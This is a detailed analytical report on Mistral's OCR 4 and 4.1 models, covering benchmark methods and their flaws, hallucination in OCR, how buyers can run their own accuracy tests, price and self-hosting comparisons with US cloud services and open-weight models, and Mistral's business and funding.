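olmOCR-bench applies pass-or-fail checks to about 1,400 pages. One check may look for a phrase in the output, while another tests whether a table cell has the right neighbour. OCR 4's 85.20 means that it passed roughly 85% of the checks. A cosmetic mistake can cost as much as a wrong amount, because each failed check counts the same. The pages are also a poor match for a back office: 42% come from mathematics papers, according to Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench*.

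Mistral says both public benchmarks mark some correct output as wrong. When it reviewed its own mismatches, it found typos in the reference texts and formulas that looked identical on the page but used different code. Words split across two columns also caused failures. In another case, Mistral removed the page headers because the benchmark penalises them, then failed a check because the header text was also the page's title.

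These complaints are plausible, but Mistral also claims that the faults penalise correct output more often than they reward incorrect output. The audit it describes can't establish that, because it covered only the mismatches and so excluded any wrong text that the benchmarks had scored as correct.

OmniDocBench works differently. Its overall score is the average of three scores out of 100:

Overall = (text + tables + formulas) / 3

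The text score is based on the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the correct text, divided by the length of the text. A distance of 0.1 gives 90 points. The table score (TEDS) compares the cells and structure of the output table with those of the correct one. The formula score (CDM) draws the output and correct formulas as images and compares their characters.

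CodeSOTA's *Mistral OCR 3* gives the components for Mistral's previous model, which it tested on 1,355 pages in December 2025:

| Component | Result for OCR 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Edit distance of 0.099 | 90.1 |
| Tables | TEDS of 70.9% | 70.9 |
| Formulas | Edit distance of 0.218 | 78.2 |
| Average | | 79.7 |

An accounts department would care most about the 70.9 for tables and little about formulas, yet each makes up a third of the average. The average also hides large differences between types of document. CodeSOTA measured text accuracy of 97.9% on academic papers and 67.0% on newspapers.

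The 13-point gap between OCR 3's 79.7 and OCR 4's 93.07 is not a reliable measure of how much the model improved. CodeSOTA's formula figure is an edit distance, although the scoring rule on the same page calls for CDM. The benchmark also exists in several versions. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) notes that version 1.5 has 1,355 pages, while version 1.6 has 1,651. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) adds that matching output to the reference depends less on how a model splits up the page in version 1.6. Mistral does not say which version it used for the 93.07 score.

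Some of the improvement is probably real. Even with a perfect 100 for formulas, OCR 3 would have averaged only 87.0. If Mistral used the same pages and the same text and table scoring, OCR 4 must be better at text, tables or both, though the size of the gain is unknown.

A high OmniDocBench score is also weak evidence of accuracy on other documents. GLM-OCR, a small specialised model, scores 95.22 on version 1.6, about two points above Mistral's figure. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested the same model on PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 newly generated pages that includes invoices, medical records and contracts. Under the same scoring formula, GLM-OCR got only 68.65 on clean images and 58.31 on "real" ones, such as phone photos of printouts. The 58 models tested on PureDocBench, none of them from Mistral, scored an average of 11.6 points lower on real images than on clean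 ones. A buyer has no reason to assume that OCR 4.1 would avoid such a drop.

### Results from competitors and researchers

Pulse, a company that sells document-parsing software, tested OCR 4 on the day of its release. *Evaluating Mistral OCR 4 on PulseBench-Tab* (Sid and Ritvik, 2026) reports a score of 86.2% on 1,820 tables in nine languages. Pulse's own product came first with 93.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was just behind OCR 4 with 84.9%. Pulse designed the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about its lead over OCR 4. It had less to gain from ranking OCR 4 above the other competitors, so that part of the result is more believable.

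The most detailed figures for OCR 4.1 also come from a competitor. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, tested it in November on a set of 4,317 pages, mostly business and government documents. They work for LlamaIndex, which sells the LlamaParse software. On the table part of their test, the order is quite different from Pulse's:

| Product | Pulse's table test | LlamaIndex's table test |
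|---|---|---|
| Pulse Ultra 2 | 93.5 | 84.7 |
| Mistral OCR | 86.2 (version 4) | 81.8 (version 4.1) |
| LlamaParse (Agentic) | 79.8 | 89.9 |

Each company's product beats the other's on its own benchmark. This can happen without cheating, because a company that has spent years on merged cells will tend to think they matter and include many of them in its test. The products may also have changed between June and November. Mistral's own comparisons deserve the same suspicion, since Mistral came first in them.

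*DISCO* (Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the clinical-research company Parexel, which had no OCR product to sell, found that Mistral's OCR 3 did worse than OCR 2 on scanned forms and letters. The test was whether the extracted text contained the answers to 500 questions about the documents. It did for 84.8% of the questions with OCR 2, 61.5% with OCR 3 and 87.1% with Microsoft's Azure Document Intelligence.

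Searching for an exact string can count a harmless formatting change as an error, so Benkirane and colleagues also had a language model answer the questions from the text. The gap stayed about as large, at 80.5% against 55.5% with the best-performing instructions. On multi-page documents, the two versions did about equally well. The researchers don't explain the drop on forms. OCR 3 may have treated parts of some forms as pictures and cut them out instead of reading them.

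Mistral advertised OCR 3 with a 74% win rate. A company that processes forms and upgraded because of that figure could have lost a quarter of its answers.

### OCR 4.1 in ParseBench-2

OCR 4.1 scored 67.8 out of 100 overall and came 17th among 19 document parsers. With annotation, the option that Mistral sells as Document AI, it scored 72.5 and came 13th.

| Part of the test | OCR 4.1 | OCR 4.1 with annotation | Best parser |
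|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 85.1 | 84.5 | 91.1 |
| Formatting | 82.0 | 82.0 | 93.6 |
| Tables | 81.8 | 81.8 | 94.6 |
| Charts | 1.2 | 29.8 | 92.6 |
| Location on the page | 81.8 | 81.8 | 88.6 |
| Forms | 75.2 | 75.3 | 81.8 |

The chart score lowers the average. A score near zero usually means that a product does not turn charts into data in its default settings. Without charts, OCR 4.1 would average 81.2 and rank 13th. A company that processes only invoices can therefore ignore the overall score, but it still has stronger products to consider. Azure Document Intelligence, which ranks last of the 19 overall, would average 79.1 without charts.

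Settings can greatly change a product's score. One product from Reducto, another seller of parsing software, went from 25.2 to 73.6 on charts after the testers switched on an optional feature. If Mistral tested a rival without such a feature, the rival could have looked far worse than it is.

The scoring rules in ParseBench-2 suit business documents better than a plain average. Doulcet and colleagues class an error as critical if it can mislead a reader, for example a wrong amount or a lost "not". One critical error must lower the score of an otherwise perfect page by at least ten points, however long the page is. In an insurance notice of 56 words and symbols, changing "30 days" to "60 days" lowers the score to 83.2. On a form, writing a date in another format doesn't lower the score.

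OCR 4.1 averaged 2.02 critical errors per page, compared with 0.63 for the best LlamaParse product and 1.64 for Azure. With annotation, its average rose to 7.13. The scores for text, tables and forms barely changed, so most of the extra errors probably came from charts, where the software now returned values but got many of them wrong. A bank that feeds chart data into a financial model may be better off without these values.

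The results for marked-up text matter to lawyers because a clause crossed out in a draft contract could appear in the output as if it were still part of the text. On pages with crossed-out passages, OCR 4.1 scored 25.3, while an output with no strikethrough at all would score about 14. For underlining it scored 20.0, the same score an output with no underlining would get.

LlamaIndex chose the benchmark's pages and decided which errors count as critical, and its own products took the first three places among the parsers. It also ran each product only once, and seven of the 18 gaps between neighbours in the ranking are too small to show which product is better. Mistral OCR 4's weaknesses with charts and crossed-out text are large enough to be credible despite these problems, but its exact rank is not reliable.

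### Invented text

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes invented text, or hallucination, from ordinary misreading, such as reading a blurred "e" as "c". A model invents text when it writes a sensible word where the page has no readable word, or replaces a clear word with a different one.

One study tested 17 systems on 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Most of the archive is typewritten reports, and the scans come from worn microfilm. All the systems were open-source programs that run locally, so Mistral's models were not among them. But the study included vision-language models, and OCR 4 is probably of the same broad type.

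These models did well on the usual measure, character error rate, which is the edit distance as a percentage of the length of the correct text. The best model, Qwen 3.6, had a median rate of 1.72% per page, compared with 11.86% for the conventional program Tesseract.

Yet the models made errors that conventional programs rarely make. They added people to lists of names, even where the typing was clear. They also replaced one person or country with another, mostly in legible passages. Although instructed to mark unreadable text as illegible and not to invent anything, most of them wrote words for a patch with no recoverable text. Added names are a serious problem in this archive because people use it to trace victims of the dictatorship.

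A low character error rate can hide all of this. At 1%, a page of 2,000 characters has 20 errors, which could be 20 missing commas or every letter of two ten-letter surnames. The misread total on the stationery invoice, €1,348 instead of €1,848, is one wrong character, which is an error rate of 0.05% on a 2,000-character page with no other mistakes.

Spell-checking catches few of the errors that general vision-language models make when transcribing text. Nguyen and Zang found that when such a model gets a letter wrong, the result is a real word far more often than chance would predict. Mistakes by conventional OCR software are more likely to produce non-words, which a dictionary can flag.

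Qwen's median error rate was 1.72%, but its mean was 11.17%, because it failed almost completely on a few pages. Some models skipped large parts of a page. Others got stuck repeating the same characters, often after a long row of dots, which many paper forms use as a writing line. A buyer who looks only at the median will miss these failures, but the mean alone doesn't show whether errors are spread across all documents or concentrated in a few.

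In one ParseBench-2 example, OCR 4.1 with annotation switched on added a table of percentages to a page that contained no such table. The output scored 58.7 out of 100 under the new scoring method, but 98.6 under an older one because nearly all the real text was there.

Buyers can test for this fault with CHAOS-Bench, a benchmark for invented text that *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) lists as open source. It will show whether a model tends to invent text, but not how often the model will do so on a particular company's delivery notes.

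### Testing on the buyer's own documents

Mistral recommends that customers evaluate OCR 4 on their own documents. The software costs only a few dollars to test, and the main expense is preparing the correct answers to check its output against. If two clerks independently type in the same 1,000 values at ten seconds each, the work takes about five and a half hours in total and costs $167 at $30 an hour.

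The company should draw a random sample from recent post for each type of document, because people who pick pages by hand tend to leave out the crumpled ones. The types should reflect what makes pages hard to read: handwriting, phone photos, faxes and foreign languages. A French company can add the public set fr-bench-pdf2md, which has 721 difficult French pages according to *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026). But a model may have been trained on public pages, so the company's own pages are better evidence.

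Results by type are often more useful than the total. In this invented example, each type's share is its share of all the values the company needs:

| Document type | Share of values | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 values overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed invoices | 70% | 99.5% | 3.5 |
| Phone photos of receipts | 20% | 97% | 6 |
| Handwritten delivery notes | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| All | 100% | 98.05% | 19.5 |

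Handwritten notes account for a tenth of the values but half of the errors, which the company could not have learned from the 98% accuracy figure alone. It could give the notes to a clerk and automate the rest.

Without seeing the model's output, two people should independently enter the correct values and then settle any differences. Someone who has just read "€1,348" on a screen is more likely to read an unclear digit on creased paper as a 3. Old accounting records also contain mistakes, and if they are used as the reference, a correct reading counts as an error wherever the record is wrong.

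The test should score the values the company will use, such as the seven on the stationery invoice, not the whole page. Before the test, the company has to decide which differences are harmless. "1848.00" and "€1,848" are the same amount, but 03/04 and 04/03 are different dates, and any wrong digit in a bank account number is an error.

The sample should also include documents with missing or unreadable information, such as an invoice without an order number, an unsigned contract, a form with empty boxes, or a page with a stain over the text. The correct output in these cases is an empty value or a warning. If every field in the test has an answer, the test can't show whether the model fills in fields that should stay empty.

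The most important count is of silent errors, meaning wrong values that the software accepts without sending them to a clerk. This requires running the test with the confidence threshold that the company intends to use. Two hypothetical products on the same 1,000 values show the difference:

| Outcome | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 975 | 985 |
| Left empty by mistake | 8 | 1 |
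| Wrong, but flagged for review | 12 | 2 |
| Wrong and not flagged | 5 | 12 |

Product B is more accurate than product A (98.5% against 97.5%), but it puts more than twice as many wrong values into the accounts. If clerks already check flagged and empty values, most companies should prefer product A, as long as it doesn't flag too many correct values.

### How far to trust the test result

If a product gets 990 of 1,000 values right, its measured accuracy is 99%. The 95% margin of error is

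1.96 × √(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 percentage points. The true accuracy is then probably between 98.4% and 99.6%. That sounds precise, but it means anything from 4 to 16 errors per 1,000 values, which could be the difference between one clerk and several. Halving the margin takes four times as many values.

The margin is wider for a single document type. With 100 values from handwritten notes and an accuracy of 90%, it is nearly six points either way.

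The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't. A thousand values from the stationery example would come from only 143 invoices, and one badly creased page can spoil several values. To account for this, Doulcet and colleagues keep all the pages from one source document together when they calculate their margins. A company without a statistician can get some of the same protection by using more invoices and fewer values from each.

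A company comparing two products should test both on the same pages and look at the values that only one of them read correctly. Suppose product A makes 10 errors in 1,000 values and product B makes 17, and five of these errors are on the same values. Then only A is right on 12 values, and only B is right on five. If the products were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in seven. The result is therefore weak evidence for switching suppliers, and the company may reasonably choose on price or hosting instead.

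A company can check whether results vary between runs by sending a hundred of the test pages twice through the service it plans to buy. A company that had kept its test pages from OCR 2 and rerun them on OCR 3 would have noticed the newer version's trouble with forms in an afternoon.

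## Comparing US cloud services and open-weight models

The second product in such a test will often come from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, because many companies already have an account with one of them. When Mistral launched OCR 4, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News (2026) called $4 per 1,000 pages "way too expensive", since Google charged $1.50. Another pointed out that Microsoft's equivalent cost $10. Both prices are real, but Google's covers only the text on the page, while Microsoft's also covers the tables and headings, which OCR 4.1 includes in its $4.

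### Prices at three levels of service

These are list prices per 1,000 pages, before volume discounts:

| Service | Plain text | Layout and tables | Custom fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Document AI | $1.50 | $10 | $30 |
| Microsoft Document Intelligence | $1.50 | $10 | $30 |
| Microsoft Content Understanding | Up to $5 | $5 | About $6.50 to $8.40 |
| Amazon Textract Core | $1.50 | $15 | $25 |
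| Amazon Textract Insights | $8.50 | $8.50 | $40 |
| Mistral OCR 4.1 | $4 | $4 | $5 |

The Google prices come from Google Cloud's *Document AI pricing*, which covers a different product from Mistral's Document AI. The Amazon prices come from AWS's *Amazon Textract pricing* and are for the Oregon region, so a European buyer would need to check the price for Frankfurt or Paris. The Document Intelligence prices are approximate. They come from a Microsoft forum thread, *What is the cost of document intellegence service with form recognizer* (Naveen Kumar, K Krishna, 2025), which asked whether $1.50 or $10 applied. A moderator replied with the three figures in the table.

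The commenter was right about plain text. Processing a million pages a month costs about $1,500 with any of the three American companies and $4,000 with OCR 4.1. Mistral's batch price of $2 per 1,000 pages is still a third higher than theirs. The gap widens with volume because Amazon's price falls to $0.60 after the first million pages in a month, and Google's does after the first five million. An archive processing six million simple pages a month would pay about $4,500 to Amazon, $8,100 to Google or $12,000 to Mistral in batch mode. Mistral's cheapest option is its older model, OCR 3, at $1 in batch mode.

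The cheapest service may not support the languages a buyer needs. The Next Web reported that Mistral claims support for 170 languages. AWS's *Amazon Textract FAQs* list about 40 for printed text, not including Greek. Textract reads handwriting only in English, so it can't be used for an archive of handwritten French letters.

Of the services compared, OCR 4.1 has the lowest price for layout and tables, but Microsoft's is close. Microsoft cut the price of document extraction in Content Understanding, its newer service, by 61% to $5 per 1,000 pages and included layout in that price. OCR 4.1 still costs $1 less per 1,000 pages, or 60 cents less if the customer needs Mistral's EU endpoint. If a clerk's check costs 50 cents per page, OCR 4.1 loses that advantage when it sends two more pages per 1,000 to review than Content Understanding does.

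Mistral's price advantage is largest for custom fields. Google and Microsoft's older service each charge six times as much, and Google adds $438 a year to host each version of a custom extractor. Google's 20% discount for a three-year commitment lowers its price only to $24.

Content Understanding is again much closer, though its price is harder to predict because customers also pay for the tokens that a language model uses. Microsoft's *Pricing for Azure Content Understanding in Foundry Tools* gives illustrative prices for processing invoices of $6.54 per 1,000 pages without confidence scores and $8.37 with them. Both examples use a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, in a global deployment, so they are comparable to Mistral's global endpoint, not its European one. Microsoft says the example with confidence scores would cost about $33 with the full GPT-4.1, but its own assumption that model costs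 rise fivefold gives only about $18. A buyer can estimate the actual cost by running a few hundred invoices and reading the token counts from the results.

The more expensive services sometimes return more information. Content Understanding can give a confidence score for each extracted field and show where on the page it found the value, and Textract does both by default. Mistral does not document field scores for its Document AI. Microsoft's example costs $8.37 per 1,000 invoices, $3.37 more than Mistral's price. That difference would pay for about seven checks by a clerk, so field scores are worth buying if they save more than about seven checks per 1,000 invoices.

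### The bill for 10,000 invoices

Ready-made invoice services complicate the comparison. They return a fixed set of fields, such as the supplier, date and total, and the customer doesn't have to define a schema. For 10,000 one-page invoices a month, the bills are:

| Service | Monthly bill |
|---|---|
| Mistral Document AI | $50 |
| Microsoft Content Understanding, with confidence scores | $84 |
| Microsoft Document Intelligence, ready-made invoice model | $100 |
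| Amazon Textract, invoice service | $100 |
| Google custom extractor, with hosting | $337 |
| Amazon Textract, forms | $500 |
| Google, ready-made invoice parser | $1,000 |

Google's invoice parser is expensive here because Google charges 10 cents for each document of up to ten pages. For ten-page invoices, the price would be only $10 per 1,000 pages. Amazon's invoice service works only in English, so the company would have to use the forms service for the French stationery invoice, which supports French but costs five times as much.

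Costs in the table range from $50 to $1,000, but the services in the cheaper half differ by no more than $50, which pays for less than two hours of a clerk's time. An accounts department of this size should choose among the cheaper services by how many wrong totals reach its accounts.

Mistral's price advantage has also shrunk, because it has quadrupled its price since its first OCR model. *Unlock Unprecedented Value with Azure AI Document Intelligence Custom Extraction* (Parthasarathy, 2024) announced that Microsoft was lowering the price of custom extraction from $50 to $30 in June 2024. Microsoft then introduced a cheaper service alongside it.

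### Running the cloud companies' software on site

The Next Web saw Mistral's advantage as the combination of structured output, low cost and self-hosting. Microsoft already offers structured output and self-hosting with Document Intelligence. Customers can install it on their own computers in containers, which come in connected and disconnected versions.

A connected container reads the pages locally but sends usage figures to Microsoft for billing. It costs the same as the cloud service, according to Microsoft's *Accelerate information extraction from documents*. A disconnected container needs no internet connection once it is set up. According to Microsoft's *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments*, the customer applies for access, buys a commitment plan, and starts the container once with a connection to download a licence file. The container can't run on that file after it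 expires, so Microsoft could end the service by refusing to issue a new one, though Microsoft never receives the documents.

Microsoft publishes installation commands and hardware requirements, neither of which Mistral has published for OCR 4. Microsoft recommends eight processor cores and 24 GB of memory and lists no GPU, so an ordinary server is enough.

The disconnected plans for layout and ready-made models come in two sizes, covering up to 1.2 million or 6 million pages a year. An accounts department with 10,000 invoices a month would use a tenth of the smaller plan. An insurer that needs layout on a million pages a month would use up the larger one in six months. Plain text plans cover up to 24 million or 96 million pages a year.

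Customers also get older software on site than in the cloud. The newest containers, version 4.0, cover only plain text and layout, according to Microsoft's *Install and run containers*. Invoices, receipts and identity documents need a version from July 2023, and custom fields need one from August 2022. A hospital that wants to extract its own fields from admission forms would be running a model almost four years older than OCR 4. Mistral's container may read those forms more accurately, but the hospital would have to test both, since a newer model isn't necessarily more accurate.

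Google offers offline OCR as part of Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a private copy of parts of its cloud that is installed at the customer's site and permanently disconnected from the internet. In September 2025 Google Cloud quoted a starting price of $300,000 a month for an evaluation configuration, twice the $150,000 assumed earlier for a full year of hosting Mistral's model. The comparison is unfair to Google in that its price also covers databases, storage and other AI services.

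Its OCR service is also quite basic. Google Cloud lists 46 languages and nine handwriting scripts. *Learn about character recognition features* describes output with the positions of pages, blocks, paragraphs and words, but no custom fields. A file can have at most five pages, so the customer's software would have to split a 40-page contract into eight files. A defence ministry that already runs this private cloud may as well try the OCR, but the OCR alone wouldn't justify buying the cloud.

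Google's connected version is far cheaper. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* lists a minimum of 96 virtual processors per site at $35 each a month, or $3,360 in total. The OCR documentation covers the air-gapped version, so a buyer of the connected version should ask whether it includes OCR.

Amazon publishes no comparable option for Textract, which its FAQs list only in cloud regions. Six of these regions are in Europe, but the newer Textract Insights runs only in the United States. Unless the customer opts out, Amazon may use its documents to improve Amazon's AI services and store some of them in another region. A European company that chooses Textract should opt out before sending any documents.

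Amazon can install its Outposts racks in a customer's building, but they depend on a connection to an Amazon region, and AWS writes that they are not designed for disconnected use. It plans to let European customers connect them to its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany. AWS (2025) also introduced AI Factories, in which the customer supplies the space and electricity and Amazon installs and operates the AI equipment. A bank interested in either option would need to check whether Textract is available on it.

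Self-hosting therefore distinguishes Mistral from Amazon and, for buyers without a very large budget, from Google, but not from Microsoft, which has sold offline document reading for years. Mistral may still offer a newer model at a lower price, but it doesn't publish its licence fee, so the low cost in The Next Web's combination can be confirmed only for the hosted API.

### Models that anyone can download

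Organisations can use an open-weight model without going through a cloud service or a salesperson. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, released Unlimited-OCR on 22 June 2026, the day before OCR 4 came out. The model's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell it, provided they keep the copyright notice. A hospital can download such a model and start reading forms the same day, without signing a contract, counting pages or being audited.

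Baidu also develops PaddleOCR-VL. Its October 2025 and January 2026 versions have 0.9 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and includes a licence to the contributors' patents. PaddleOCR-VL is a pipeline, so the customer also has to run a layout model.

Tencent, another Chinese company, developed HunyuanOCR with academic partners. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* describes a single model that reads the whole page and has a language component of half a billion parameters. The model runs on servers through a program called vLLM, and on laptops, consumer GPUs and ordinary processors through another called llama.cpp. It can also extract named fields, so a hospital would not need a second in-house model for that task, whereas it would with Mistral's Document AI.

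European companies should check Tencent's licence before installing its model. Tencent has released several other Hunyuan models under terms that exclude the EU, the UK and South Korea, so companies there may be able to download a model they don't have permission to use.

LightOn, a French company, offers a European alternative. Its LightOnOCR-2, released in January 2026, has one billion parameters, reads whole pages and is licensed under Apache 2.0. A public body that must explain its choice of supplier may find a French model easier to defend than a Chinese one. The developer's country matters less for confidentiality, because a model on a server with no outgoing connections can't send data to its developer. The IT department should still inspect the code that comes with the weights.

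All these models are small by current standards. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a billion parameters take up 2 GB of memory. Page images and generated text need additional memory, but one modest GPU should be enough.

Two commenters in the Hacker News thread already use open-weight models. One had put thousands of pages through a self-hosted Infinity-Parser2 "for pennies", and the other used small models from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family. Their experience doesn't show how accurate these models would be on another company's documents, and small specialised models have lost many points on phone photos in tests. Open-weight models belong in the same trial as the paid products, on the same pages. The trial should also check whether each model returns block types, bounding boxes and usable confidence scores, because a company whose clerks depend on these features would otherwise have to build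 them itself.

### What a page costs on a rented server

The software is free, so the basic running cost comes from the server:

Cost per 1,000 pages = 1,000 × server price per hour / pages per hour

Assuming a GPU server costs $2 an hour and processes two pages a second (7,200 an hour), 1,000 pages would cost about $0.28, one fourteenth of Mistral's standard price. At one page every five seconds, they would cost $2.78, more than Mistral charges in batch mode.

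Speed therefore matters as much as the hourly price, and developers are still finding ways to increase it. HunyuanOCR-1.5 uses a helper model of about 91 million parameters to propose a block of tokens in one step. The main model checks the whole block at once and keeps the tokens up to the first one it rejects. In Tencent's tests, this made the model 2.14 times as fast under vLLM. Going from two pages a second to 4.28 would cut the cost to 13 cents. The gain is likely to be smaller on a server reading many pages at once, because the method uses idle computing capacity and a busy server has less of it.

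Idle time has the opposite effect. A server that runs all month costs $1,460 whether or not any pages arrive:

| Pages per month | Hours of actual reading | Per 1,000 pages, paying only for those hours | Per 1,000 pages, server on all month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 | $0.28 | $146 |
| 1 million | 139 | $0.28 | $1.46 |
| 5 million | 694 | $0.28 | $0.29 |

At a million pages a month, running the server permanently costs almost exactly what Google, Microsoft and Amazon charge for plain text extraction, and adding a backup server would double the cost. An archive can avoid this by renting the server for only six days, but an insurer needs it running all the time because it has to read accident reports whenever they arrive.

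Most of the remaining cases depend on staff costs. With one server always on, the insurer would save $2,540 a month compared with Mistral's standard price for a million pages. If an engineer costs $60 an hour, that pays for 42 hours of work, or about one week a month. Installing the model will take longer, though a stable system may need less time afterwards. Compared with the batch price, the saving is only $540, or nine hours of work, which one difficult software update could use up.

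### What a paid contract adds

A company that must keep its documents on its own servers needs hardware and staff whether it uses Mistral's model or an open-weight one, so Mistral's only extra cost is the licence. If that fee were close to the $43,800 a year that Sarvam charges for one server, the buyer would have reason to ask what it gets for the money.

Support is the best reason to pay for a commercial service. When an open-weight model stops working after a driver update, the company's own engineer has to find out why, perhaps with help from a forum. A supplier with an agreed response time can be worth a lot to a hospital that needs help at seven in the morning. The hospital could also pay a local IT firm to maintain an open-weight model and remain free to change firms.

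A company that uses an open-weight model must follow security announcements and install patches itself, because nobody is obliged to fix the model or the program that runs it. But the model can't be withdrawn. A bank can validate one version and keep it for ten years, test it for security weaknesses without asking permission, and keep any version it has trained on its own forms, all of which Mistral's terms restrict.

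Paying Mistral adds only limited protection against losses from errors. The MIT and Apache licences on open-weight models exclude the developer's liability, so a company that pays the wrong supplier because of a misread bank account number bears the loss. Mistral usually caps compensation at a year's payments, so its customers would still bear most of a large loss. With a $43,800 licence, the cap would not cover a single wrong payment of $100,000. Checking new bank accounts by hand would protect the company better.

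### Choosing by workload

Organisations without engineers have the fewest options. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all sell programming interfaces rather than finished invoice systems, so somebody has to connect them to the accounting software. A small firm should first check whether that software already includes OCR. If not, an IT supplier can connect a ready-made invoice model, which at least avoids designing and testing a schema.

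In the table, the open-weight figure assumes a million pages a month on a $2 server that is always on.

| Workload | What to test first | Price per 1,000 pages | When to choose something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text in high volume | Google's or Amazon's plain text service | $1.50, falling to $0.60 | Amazon doesn't support the language or handwriting, or engineers can keep a server busy with an open-weight model |
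| Complex tables | OCR 4.1 and Microsoft Content Understanding, on the same pages | $4 and $5 | A dearer product saves more in clerks' time than it adds to the bill |
| Confidential files | An open-weight model on the organisation's own server | About $1.50 before staff | The organisation needs a supplier to call, in which case it should get quotes for Mistral's and Microsoft's containers |
| No engineers | OCR built into the accounting software, or Microsoft's ready-made invoice model set up by an IT supplier | $10 for Microsoft's model, plus the supplier's fee | The volume grows enough to pay for a developer, who could then connect Mistral's Document AI at $5 |

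## How document processing fits Mistral's business

An insurer that sends Mistral a million pages a month at the standard price pays $48,000 a year. Mistral expects to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, which would take almost 21,000 such insurers on OCR alone. In September it counted just over 125 large customers. Page fees are therefore probably a small part of its income, and OCR is worth more to the company if its users later buy other products.

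### What Mistral sells to enterprises

| What the customer buys | How Mistral charges | Example in document work |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the API | By the token, or by the page for OCR | OCR 4.1 and Document AI |
| Private deployment | By contract | The OCR container |
| Custom models and engineering | By contract | The European Patent Office's model |
| Computing capacity | By contract, often over several years | None needed for OCR alone |

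Mistral AI (2026) wrote in August that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. Since anyone can download many of these models, much of the company's income presumably comes from the accompanying software and support. TIME (2026) describes this openness as a business strategy: Mistral builds the models and helps customers run them on their own infrastructure.

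Mistral's product for custom work, Forge, trains models on a customer's data. Mistral used the same training environment for Large 4, its biggest model. The company's newest business is renting out computing capacity from data centres it is building in Europe.

Mistral has not published how much each of the four brings in. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, an analysis of the company's finances, describes a bundle of models, tools and European computing for buyers that want to stay outside American and Chinese control. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) supports having several sources of income, but describes the difficulty of making these activities work together without taking on the constraints of all of them.

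### Revenue, funding and valuation

When The Next Web covered OCR 4 in June, it mentioned funding talks that valued Mistral at nearly €20 billion. *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) had described the talks on 12 June, citing Bloomberg. They ended in a deal, and on 8 September Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion (about $24 billion).

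*Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares the new round with the one in September 2025, when Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led that round. Samsung Electronics led the new one, together with the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission set up this fund, worth roughly €5 billion, so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* also lists the Luxembourg state and funds managed by BlackRock among the new investors.

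The $1 billion in revenue is a forecast. Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, says the company is on track to reach it, according to Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. Co-founder and chief executive Arthur Mensch expects to beat it if current trends continue.

In February, Mensch gave an earlier figure of more than $400 million in annualised revenue, up from $20 million a year before, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. Mistral calculates this figure by multiplying one month's sales by 12, so it had sold a little over $33 million in the month before.

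If the forecast uses the same method, Mistral needs about $83 million of sales in December 2026 to meet it. If monthly sales rose evenly from $33 million in January to that level, the company would take in about $700 million over the year, well short of $1 billion. The investors' valuation is about 34 times those sales, which makes sense only if sales keep growing fast.

### From reading pages to larger contracts

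Document AI is Mistral's most reliable way to sell more to its OCR customers, because the second model, which fills in the customer's fields, is also Mistral's. The insurer with a million pages a month would pay another $12,000 a year for Document AI.

Search Toolkit is a less direct route to revenue. Mistral gives the software away, so it earns nothing when a developer uses the toolkit to index a company's OCR results. It can earn money if the finished search system uses a Mistral model to write answers. But OCR 4 produces ordinary Markdown and JSON, which a developer can pass just as easily to a model from OpenAI or Google.

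Private deployments could lead to Mistral's largest contracts. A hospital has to talk to Mistral's sales staff to get the container, and its IT department then works with the company for months. If the standard model reads the hospital's admission forms badly, Mistral is well placed to offer a custom version. This is an inference from how the products fit together. The Next Web makes a similar inference, writing that the document reader "pulls customers into the rest of its stack", but gives no example of such a customer.

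The published customer stories don't supply one either. Mistral AI reports on its home page that BNP Paribas has cut its know-your-customer process from weeks to days, and a manager at the bank credits Mistral with gains in coding, research and surveillance. The bank clearly uses Mistral for several kinds of work, including one that involves a lot of paperwork, but the page doesn't show that the bank started with OCR or uses OCR at all. The European Patent Office's project included custom training from the trial onwards. The two early users quoted in the OCR 4 launch post, Rogo and Anaqua, comment only on the document reader. Anaqua, which manages companies' patents and trademarks, found it about four times as fast per page as its existing provider.

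It is at least as plausible that customers buy Mistral's language models first and add OCR later as the other way round. A bank that already has a contract for the language models may add OCR because its legal and security departments have approved the supplier.

Mistral would need few conversions for the strategy to pay off. If all of the forecast $1 billion came from 125 customers, each would pay $8 million a year on average. The true average is lower, since smaller customers also contribute. A hundred insurers that each process a million pages a month together pay $4.8 million a year in page fees. If one of them became an average large customer, it would bring in more than the page fees of all hundred. This may be why a company with a trillion-parameter model also processes invoices, though the conversion rate that would confirm it is not public.

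### Selling through competitors

Microsoft distributes OCR 4 through Foundry, and Amazon distributes it through SageMaker. Both companies also offer their own document readers. In June, Mistral announced that OCR 4 would soon be available in Parse Document, a text-extraction function from the American data company Snowflake.

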